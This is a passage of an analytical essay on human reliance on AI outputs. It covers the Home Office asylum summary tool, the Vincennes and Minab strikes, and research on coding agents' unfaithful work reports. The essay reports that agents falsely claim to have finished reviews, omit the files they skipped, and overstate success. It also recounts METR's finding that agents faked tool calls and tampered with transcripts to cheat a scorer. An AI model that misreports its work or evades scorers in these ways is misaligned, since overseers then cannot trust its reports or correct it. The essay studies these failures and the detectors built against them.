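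The specialists protected claimants by removing the worst summaries, but as a result the Home Office pilot can't show how often a caseworker would notice a bad one. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, planted wrong suggestions in their mammography study. Even after the removals, six of the 26 caseworkers who replied had some doubts about the remaining summaries.

The evaluators also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. A pilot of this size would probably have missed the harm even if nobody had removed the bad summaries. Nine per cent of 334 cases is about 30 bad summaries, and if one in ten of those led to a wrong decision, there would have been three wrong decisions. Many decisions fall short for other reasons. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that the Home Office wants at least 75% of decisions to get one of its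 top two quality scores, and its main asylum offices had missed their quality targets for over two years. If a quarter of the pilot's decisions fell short anyway, that would be more than 80, and three more would not stand out.

The saving of 23 minutes does not account for the specialists' time. If a specialist has to read the whole transcript to check a summary, and reads at the speed of a caseworker who has no summary, the check takes about three times the 23 minutes saved.

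The evaluators interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied on the tool too much. None thought that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people can be influenced without noticing, as some of the shoppers studied by Wang and colleagues seem to have been.

### The 45 failures

The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. A few days earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the minister then responsible cited the duty to read all the evidence and the routine quality checks on interviews and decisions. He said the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback. He did not mention having a specialist check each summary first, as happened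 in the pilot.

Home Office specialists checked some summaries afterwards. Of the 203 they examined between April and July, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The remaining 19 appear in neither group. If those 19 had no result, the failure rate among the rest was 24%.

These figures come from the Home Office's replies to a freedom of information request about quality checks after the rollout. According to a September reply quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, which means factual agreement with the interview. The marking form has three other criteria. One of them, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail.

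A summary that omitted the police visit could therefore pass if everything in it was true and it gave the caseworker a general idea of the case. A strict specialist might still call it useless because of the omission, but the definition doesn't require that.

The rise from 9% to 22% is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the pilot, missing information was a ground for removing a summary. In the later checks, missing information was not a separate ground for failure, but a summary could fail for not being useful. The summaries may have got worse, or the specialists may have applied a different standard.

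Specialists also disagree with one another. Failed or flagged summaries go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If all 45 of the original failures were among the 56, at least 15 of them did not fail again. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* relays a second failure rate of 15% (30 of 203). This may be the better estimate if the second reviewers were more careful than the first.

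Critics have stressed that the specialists checked only 203 summaries. Open Rights Group puts the share at 0.3%, but the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The figure rests on an estimate of about 70,000 cases over four months, some of which may not have had a summary. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the sample is large enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, between about 17% and 28% after allowing for chance. The small share still matters because nobody outside the caseworker's office checked the summaries of nearly all the other claimants.

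Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 22%, even 2,000 summaries would include about 440 that a specialist would fail. Caseworkers may not notice the faults, or they may notice them and not bother to report them.

There is no sign yet that the tool has sped up the system as a whole. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has been 29% longer. Changes in staffing or in the mix of claims could explain this, and decisions might have been even slower without the tool.

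### Does the tool only assist?

The government's main reply to its critics is that people make the decisions. Norris called the tool "an aid to case working" and said nobody can use it to decide a claim. A Home Office spokesperson later told the magazine WIRED that AI tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

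According to the legal opinion for Open Rights Group, even if a person takes every decision, a caseworker who relies on a summary instead of the transcript may overlook a relevant fact or base a refusal on a false one, and either could make the refusal unlawful. The opinion adds that without proper safeguards, the process would probably not be rigorous enough for people who face torture if they return.

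Most of these conclusions describe risks, and they depend on caseworkers relying on the summary. The opinion is firmer about secrecy, arguing that claimants have a right to know about the tool and to see the text it produced about them, and that failing to tell them "is likely to be unlawful". The organisation's later report applies that phrase more widely, to the Home Office's failure to follow the government's guidance on AI.

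In his reply, Norris does not answer the point about secrecy. According to Illingworth, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants about the use of AI. A claimant who knew about the summary could point out that it left out the police visit, however conscientious the caseworker was.

The two sides also seem to disagree about what caseworkers must do. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, state that caseworkers have no duty to verify AI output against the original material, while Norris says that they must read all the evidence. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. Someone who has read the summary first may also pass quickly over a fact it left out, because the omission made that fact seem unimportant.

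Illingworth sees a contradiction in the government's case. Ministers say that the tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read everything, but the pilot measured the saving as a reduction in the time spent reviewing transcripts. If caseworkers save that time by reading the summary in place of part of the transcript, they are not reading everything.

A more favourable explanation is that the summary helped caseworkers read faster, as people do when they know roughly what a document contains. Caseworkers told the evaluators that it refreshed their memory and showed them the basis of the claim. The pilot can't show which explanation is right, because it recorded how long the review took but not what the caseworker absorbed. The Home Office could find out by removing an important fact from the summaries of some closed cases, then counting how many caseworkers mention that fact in a practice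 decision.

Caseworkers' working conditions make careful reading less likely. Before the summaries went into general use, the inspection by Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that managers had concentrated on productivity, with little or no comparable emphasis on quality, and that rushed recruitment and shortened training had contributed to the decline. A new caseworker who is behind on a weekly target has a strong reason to rely on the summary alone.

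The inspectorate may look at the tools next. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year, but would not confirm which ones it was considering. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

### The USS Vincennes

Caseworkers have time to go back to the transcript, but on 3 July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes had only a few minutes to identify an aircraft approaching them over the Persian Gulf. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The crew mistook the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

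The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded data that investigators could compare with what the crew remembered and reported. According to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military code.

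The inquiry found a possible source for the military code. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and an operator had left the device that reads identification signals pointed at that area. The device may have picked up a real signal from a military aircraft there instead of the airliner's.

The reports of a descent had no such explanation. Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed and that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. Once one person had identified the aircraft as an F-14, others seem to have interpreted later readings to fit an attack. The operators at Three Mile Island had similarly explained away the hot drain pipe.

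The screen design made the mistake harder to catch. The captain's large displays did not show altitude, which appeared as a number on smaller screens. Someone had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, endorsed the inquiry's findings but called for better displays, so that commanders would not have to shift their attention between screens for vital data.

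According to Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged this. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was no threat. The airliner's crew could have identified their plane, but the Vincennes sent most of its warnings on a military emergency frequency that the airliner had no equipment to receive.

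### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. These figures come from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that relays a Bloomberg investigation.

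The newsletter's headline goes further than the findings beneath it. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review, said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Kalinin (2026) names the AI system as Maven in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A Failure of Intelligence and Technology"), an account of the same investigation in the Ukrainian magazine Focus. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis from a month after the strike, also treats it as a failure of intelligence.

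Maven is a targeting system from the American software company Palantir. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, because several teams can work at once and planners may have prepared many targets before the war.

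Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

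Palantir's statement could be true even if reliance on Maven contributed to the deaths. If a database lists a building as a military site because of an old photograph, software can pass on the listing without malfunctioning. A better screen would then help only if it revealed the problem in the source record, for example by showing the photograph's date. Amodei's statement does not rule out such an error either, because the human who makes the final decision may have only the same outdated material.

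None of these accounts shows that Maven's display caused the strike. Judging that would require investigators to publish what the officers saw on their screens, whether the screens showed the images' age, how long the officers looked and what else they checked. Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and that officials said warnings had been ignored. If so, at least some of the information needed to prevent the strike existed.

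The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting rules and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence, although the military had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. Whether this helps will depend on what information the AI is given. Comparing a target with last week's satellite images could reveal a school that an old file missed, but rereading the old file would add no new evidence.

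In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased after the military introduced AI targeting, but the timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase.

### Who could have corrected the mistake

| | Asylum summaries | USS Vincennes | Minab |
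|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | Interview transcript | Radar and identification data | Intelligence files and satellite images |
| Reported fault | Errors and omissions in summaries | Crew reports that contradicted the data | Outdated files and images, among other causes |
| Could the person deciding see the source record? | Yes, but pilot summaries had no page references | Yes, partly on other screens | Not published |
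| Time available | About 72 minutes per transcript in the pilot, without a summary | Under four minutes | Not published |
| Who could object beforehand? | The claimant, but only to the transcript | The crew and nearby ships | Officials who gave warnings, according to press reports |

The right remedy depends on where the error is. A caseworker who doubts a summary can check the transcript, which the claimant has had a chance to correct. On the Vincennes, the recorded altitude contradicted the reports of a descent, but someone had to think of checking it again in the middle of a battle. If the reports about Minab are right, the files themselves were out of date, so checking them again would not have been enough without a new photograph of the building.

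In all three cases, the people with the most to lose knew things the official did not. The airliner's pilots knew they were climbing on a scheduled flight, and everyone in Minab's school knew it was a school. Nobody could have shown them a draft of the decision and asked for corrections. The Home Office can do this with a claimant, who already has the right to correct a much longer document. This would add some delay, and some claimants would dispute the wording of accurate summaries. But the woman whose summary left out the police visit would probably spot the gap in a few minutes, without searching 50 pages.

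## What AI agents report about their own work

Someone who gives a task to an AI agent can often open its trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results, but may read only the agent's own work report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes developers who hand over a task and come back later to a message about what the agent did. Some practise "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and barely reviewing the code.

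The length of traces helps explain this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, while the median report had four claims. When a job runs over several sessions, the next agent may also start from the last one's notes and build on a false claim that no person has read.

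The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators even though an engineer had designed it. An AI agent's report lacks even that safeguard, because the same model whose work the user wants to judge also writes the report, and nothing guarantees that it matches the trace of what the agent did.

### Five reviews of a set of files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overclaim. The paper defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's trace shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. An agent can overclaim even if the work it delivers is correct.

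Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. In the two document tasks, agents turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief and check a collection of mathematical proofs. In the three code tasks, they audit the security of a billing service, review infrastructure settings, and decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. They did not break any tools, and they checked that every set would fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In the prompts, they asked agents to report how they had scoped their review.

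To find out what an agent had read, the researchers looked for lines of text that appear in only one file. They counted a file as touched if a tool call brought at least one such line into the agent's context. Seeing the file's name was not enough. They also counted files read by subagents, which are agents that take on part of the job. This standard is lenient because one line of a 500-line file is enough.

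The researchers then sorted the reviews into four groups:

- All files touched: at least one unique line from every file reached the agent.
- Admission: the agent missed some files and disclosed this.
- Omission: the agent missed some files and did not disclose it, but did not claim to have read everything either.
- Explicit overclaim: the agent missed some files but claimed a complete review.

The trace alone showed whether an agent had touched every file. For the incomplete reviews, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of files the agent had touched, then chose one of the other three verdicts.

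Twelve models did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. In 67.9% of the resulting 1,140 reviews, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% were explicit overclaims and 27.5% were omissions. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, for a total of 80.4%.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Misleading in total |
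|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
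| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

An agent's claim to have reviewed everything was therefore weak evidence that it had. Agents touched every file in 366 reviews and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if all 366 complete reviews came with such a claim, only 47% of the claims would have been true. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

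The false claims often hid real problems. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The overclaiming agents missed defects mostly because they had not read enough. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but they had told their users to look further.

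Even the 32.4% is an overestimate, partly because an agent can touch a file without reading much of it. In 17.8% of the reviews that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

Having agents divide the work among subagents did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 reviews by six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required agents to use subagents or forbade it. Agents that had to use them were more likely to touch every file, but 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher when subagents were required than when they were forbidden. Anthropic has acknowledged a related fault in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, which states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

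The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The rates of false claims come from long, tedious reviews and are probably higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

### Should silence count as misleading?

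Every work report leaves out most of what the agent did, and an experienced reviewer may search for the relevant files instead of opening all of them. An agent that lists five bugs without mentioning its coverage has made no false statement. If only explicit overclaims count as misleading, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports falls from 80.4% to 52.8%.

Counting omissions seems right in OverclaimBench because the users had asked for a review of all the files and an account of what the review covered. Someone who asks a mechanic which tyres were checked, and is told only about a worn front tyre, will probably assume that the other three are fine. Counting omissions would be harder to defend if the prompt had only asked the agent to find some bugs.

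Counting omissions as misleading changes how the models compare. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews and Claude Fable 5 in 73.6%, so Grok looks far less misleading if only explicit claims count. With omissions included, both models misled in about 76% of incomplete reviews. Users can check Fable's false claims against the trace, but Grok's silent reviews contain no claim to check. On average, though, silent reviews missed fewer of the planted defects than overclaiming reviews did. Their miss rate of 42.0% was closer to that of complete reviews.

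Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed a program was complete though it had never run the final version.

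Penalising every false claim would favour reports that claim very little, just as it does with summaries. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing evaluators on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one so hedged that it hides real progress. A good evaluator would give all three the same credit for the work, but would give full credit for reporting only to the accurate one.

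### Reports from real coding sessions

OverclaimBench tests agents on tasks designed to tempt them. Yang and colleagues instead studied ordinary use. They sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers chose to record, and took at most one work report from each, for a total of 435. One researcher compared each report with the trace up to that point, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established.

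Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. An unfaithful claim can still be true, since an agent may announce a fix without evidence that it works, and the fix may work anyway.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported.

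| Kind of unfaithful claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
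| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They may also differ from the shares among all unfaithful claims, since they cover only the ones a user noticed.

Most of the examples involve work the agent really did, which makes its reports easy to believe. One agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to connect to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. A faithful report would have described the test and said that the agent had not yet tried the plugin in the real program.

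Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took over 32 minutes. These times leave out the pauses before the user's next message, so they miss much of the time people spent reading, checking and typing. They also include some time spent finishing work that the user would have needed anyway, such as sending the changes to the right place.

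Users were also unhappier. A language model classed 40% of their messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. The researchers reviewed the model's labels. Broken software would annoy people even if the agent had described it accurately, so the false claims may account for only part of the difference.

### A detector that checks claims one by one

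Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a work report and the trace up to that point, but not the user's later complaints.

1. It picks out the claims in the report that the trace could support or contradict.
2. It looks for the relevant records. For a claim of success, it checks which outcomes and conditions the agent tested. For a claim about a particular file or version, it checks that the evidence concerns that file or version.
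3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the evidence and its reasons.

In one case, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button instead.

The researchers compared FaithDetector with the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and the simple request caught 60%. Of the claims that FaithDetector flagged, 91% were unfaithful, compared with 79% for the simple request. The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims tested were unfaithful. FaithDetector found about 420 of them and raised about 40 false alarms.

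As with software that looks for misleading charts, a larger share of the warnings would be false if faults were rarer. The test also relied on labels from the team that built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes. In one disagreement, an agent claimed that an installation command had created a file. The annotators accepted this as the command's normal effect, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked whether the file existed.

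### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection of sessions to measure how much of the work a report mentions. On average, reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in a trace from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

A report with four claims can't cover 59 actions, and few users would want it to. The figures are more worrying because a short report was almost no indication of problems with the work. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

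Some reports also described actions that were missing from the trace. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. The researchers do not estimate how common this is, because the model they used to judge claims accepted too many. It accepted 66 of 99 claims, while a person reading the same traces accepted 36.

They also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned. They reduced the plan, the trace and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command, and calculated

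drift = share of the report found in order in the plan − share found in order in the trace

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file, edits it and reads it again. If it reports an edit and a test run, both reported steps are in the plan but only the edit is in the trace, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. Drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this to mean that agents describe their work as closer to the plan than it was. But part of the correlation follows from the formula. If the trace contains the whole plan in order, everything the report shares with the plan is also in the trace, and the drift can't be above zero. So only sessions that departed from the plan could have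 positive drift, however the agents wrote their reports.

### Rewards for looking finished

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program grades the agent's attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this may reward agents for appearing to finish a task. If the grader can't tell whether the agent read every file, a confident report may score higher than an honest account of what is missing.

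If a grader sees only the report and gives 1 point for a claim of completion and 0.5 for an admission that work remains, a model that finishes 40 of 100 long tasks earns 40 + 30 = 70 points by reporting honestly. It earns 100 by always claiming to have finished. If the grader also checks the trace in a random quarter of cases and gives −1 for a false claim, a false claim earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average, the same as an admission. If the grader checks more often than that, an admission earns more on average than a false claim.

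The problem predates agents. Smyth and colleagues recount a 2024 finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human ratings could make a model better at convincing its raters without a matching gain in correctness. OpenAI later gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, saying that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

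That remedy does not seem to have been enough. OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models after introducing it, and 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. One possible reason is that the two situations differ for the agent during a task, since a missing tool stops it but nothing stops it from skipping the last ten files.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) proves that if training rewards depend on an agent's text but not its behaviour, some gap between the two is inevitable. In Shin's experiments on older models, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open files one at a time, then took a shortcut, in all ten trials. Across the experiments, removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from 0% to 75%. The proof doesn't cover training in which graders also see the trace of the agent's actions, as they do in some training methods.

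Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation that does not depend on grading mistakes. If the training tasks were short enough that models always did the work they reported, doing the work and claiming to have done it would always have earned the same reward. A model could have learned to do either, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. Better graders would not fix this unless developers also added tasks that models are likely to leave unfinished.

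No one has tested either explanation directly on overclaiming. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that cheating was most common on its hardest tasks, where claiming success saves the most work, and both explanations fit that finding.

### A false report and an intention to deceive

A report can mislead its reader without any attempt to mislead. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define a false completion report by comparing two yes-or-no judgements, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. One is whether the trace supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The other is whether the report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

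completed according to the trace < completed according to the report

This happens only when the first value is 0 and the second is 1. An agent that fails and admits the failure is faithful, as is one that uses a different source from the one requested and discloses the change. Neither this definition nor OverclaimBench's definition of overclaiming refers to what the agent wanted or believed.

An agent may make a false statement about its review without intending to deceive, even when its context held the record of which files it had opened. A language model may end a review with the kind of sentence that reviews usually end with, without using that record. A person who signed the same statement with the list in front of them would look dishonest.

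Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict false completion reports from the internal activity of three small open models. When the predicted risk was high, their system told the agent to recheck its steps. This reduced false reports by an average of 40.6%, which suggests that many of them came from a failure to check. The reduction doesn't rule out intent, since telling a model to look for errors might also discourage it from hiding them. The classifier's success also doesn't show that the models knew their reports were false, because the classifier may have detected signs of a failed tool call.

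Behaviour that makes sense only as concealment would be stronger evidence of intent. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's account of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Such behaviour is hard to attribute to carelessness, unlike leaving a file unread, which could easily be an oversight.

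Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company's monitoring found no "long-horizon strategic deception or oversight evasion". It also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and in some cases more willing to follow instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A model's individual statements can therefore still need checking even when its developer has found no sign of long-term scheming.

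### What developers ask for, and what their tests show

Developers' rules for their models already forbid most of these reports. Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, rules out creating false impressions through false statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. Claude is also meant to convey no more confidence than it has and to be honest about what it did and didn't do. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, lists truthfulness, calibration and non-deception among the properties the company tests.

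OpenAI's Model Spec counts as a form of lying any deliberate withholding of information that would change the user's understanding. It also tells models to express uncertainty where it matters and to say where a response falls short of the request.

An agent that claims to have read 40 files after opening 30 breaks both sets of rules. It is less clear whether an omission breaks the Model Spec's rule on lying, because that rule uses the word "deliberately". An omission still conflicts with the requirement to be open about unfinished work, which applies whatever the reason for the gap.

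Developers' own tests show improvement on some measures. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models, published in June, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. The card also describes failures in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that Anthropic drew on 886 real internal sessions, and that the recurring faults included skipping checks that required almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

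The 4.6% figure is much lower than the result from OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of 100 reviews. Both can be accurate because the tasks differ. Summarising code that is already in front of the model takes little effort, while OverclaimBench was built around the tedious work of reading every file in a large collection. A low rate of misleading reports on one test is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another.

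Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If it makes models more honest, the published rates of dishonesty are too low.

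OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own results. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. OpenAI added in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The newest Claude models sometimes have the opposite fault. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that on long tasks the model may stop before the work is done and end with a list of what remains. This is inconvenient, but the list is the disclosure that most of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench lacked. Anthropic suggests instructing the model not to stop while work remains. That instruction could make the model more likely to claim falsely that it has finished, so a developer who adds it would do well to keep asking for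 a list of anything left undone.

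## Checking an agent's work from its record of steps

A user who doubts an agent's report of its work can check it against the record of the agent's steps, but the interface usually condenses that record too. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code, is typical. It shows its plan first, with short descriptions under each step of the actions it took, such as opening a page or clicking a button. The user can collapse these descriptions into a summary. Another panel shows screenshots of the browser, and a final answer appears at the end. Apart from the screenshots, most of this is the agent's own account of its work.

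### Three studies of one display

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors with this display, then tried to improve it. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, listing the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result.

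The errors were easy to overlook. In six of the 12 aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In one pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket, but the agent had added only two. The participant trusted the log, much as the operators at Three Mile Island took the light as evidence of the valve's position.

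For the second study, the researchers made three shorter views of finished tasks by hand:

- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation view is a short text that justifies the answer, with links to screenshots.
- The specification view is a checklist of what the answer must satisfy, plus a list of the assumptions the agent made, such as that a museum member will bring no guests.

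| View | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification view did best but took longest. The gap between 39% and 65% comes from only six judgments, and each view had its own set of tasks, so harder tasks may explain some of the difference.

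The third study added the specification view to the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard | Redesigned | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
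|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the redesign only because participants rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the redesign. So the redesign seems to have made people faster at finding errors, and more confident when they missed one, without helping them find more.

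The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own text, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had falsely claimed in the trace to have met it. The tick added no evidence, but a reader could easily take it as a sign that someone had checked the claim.

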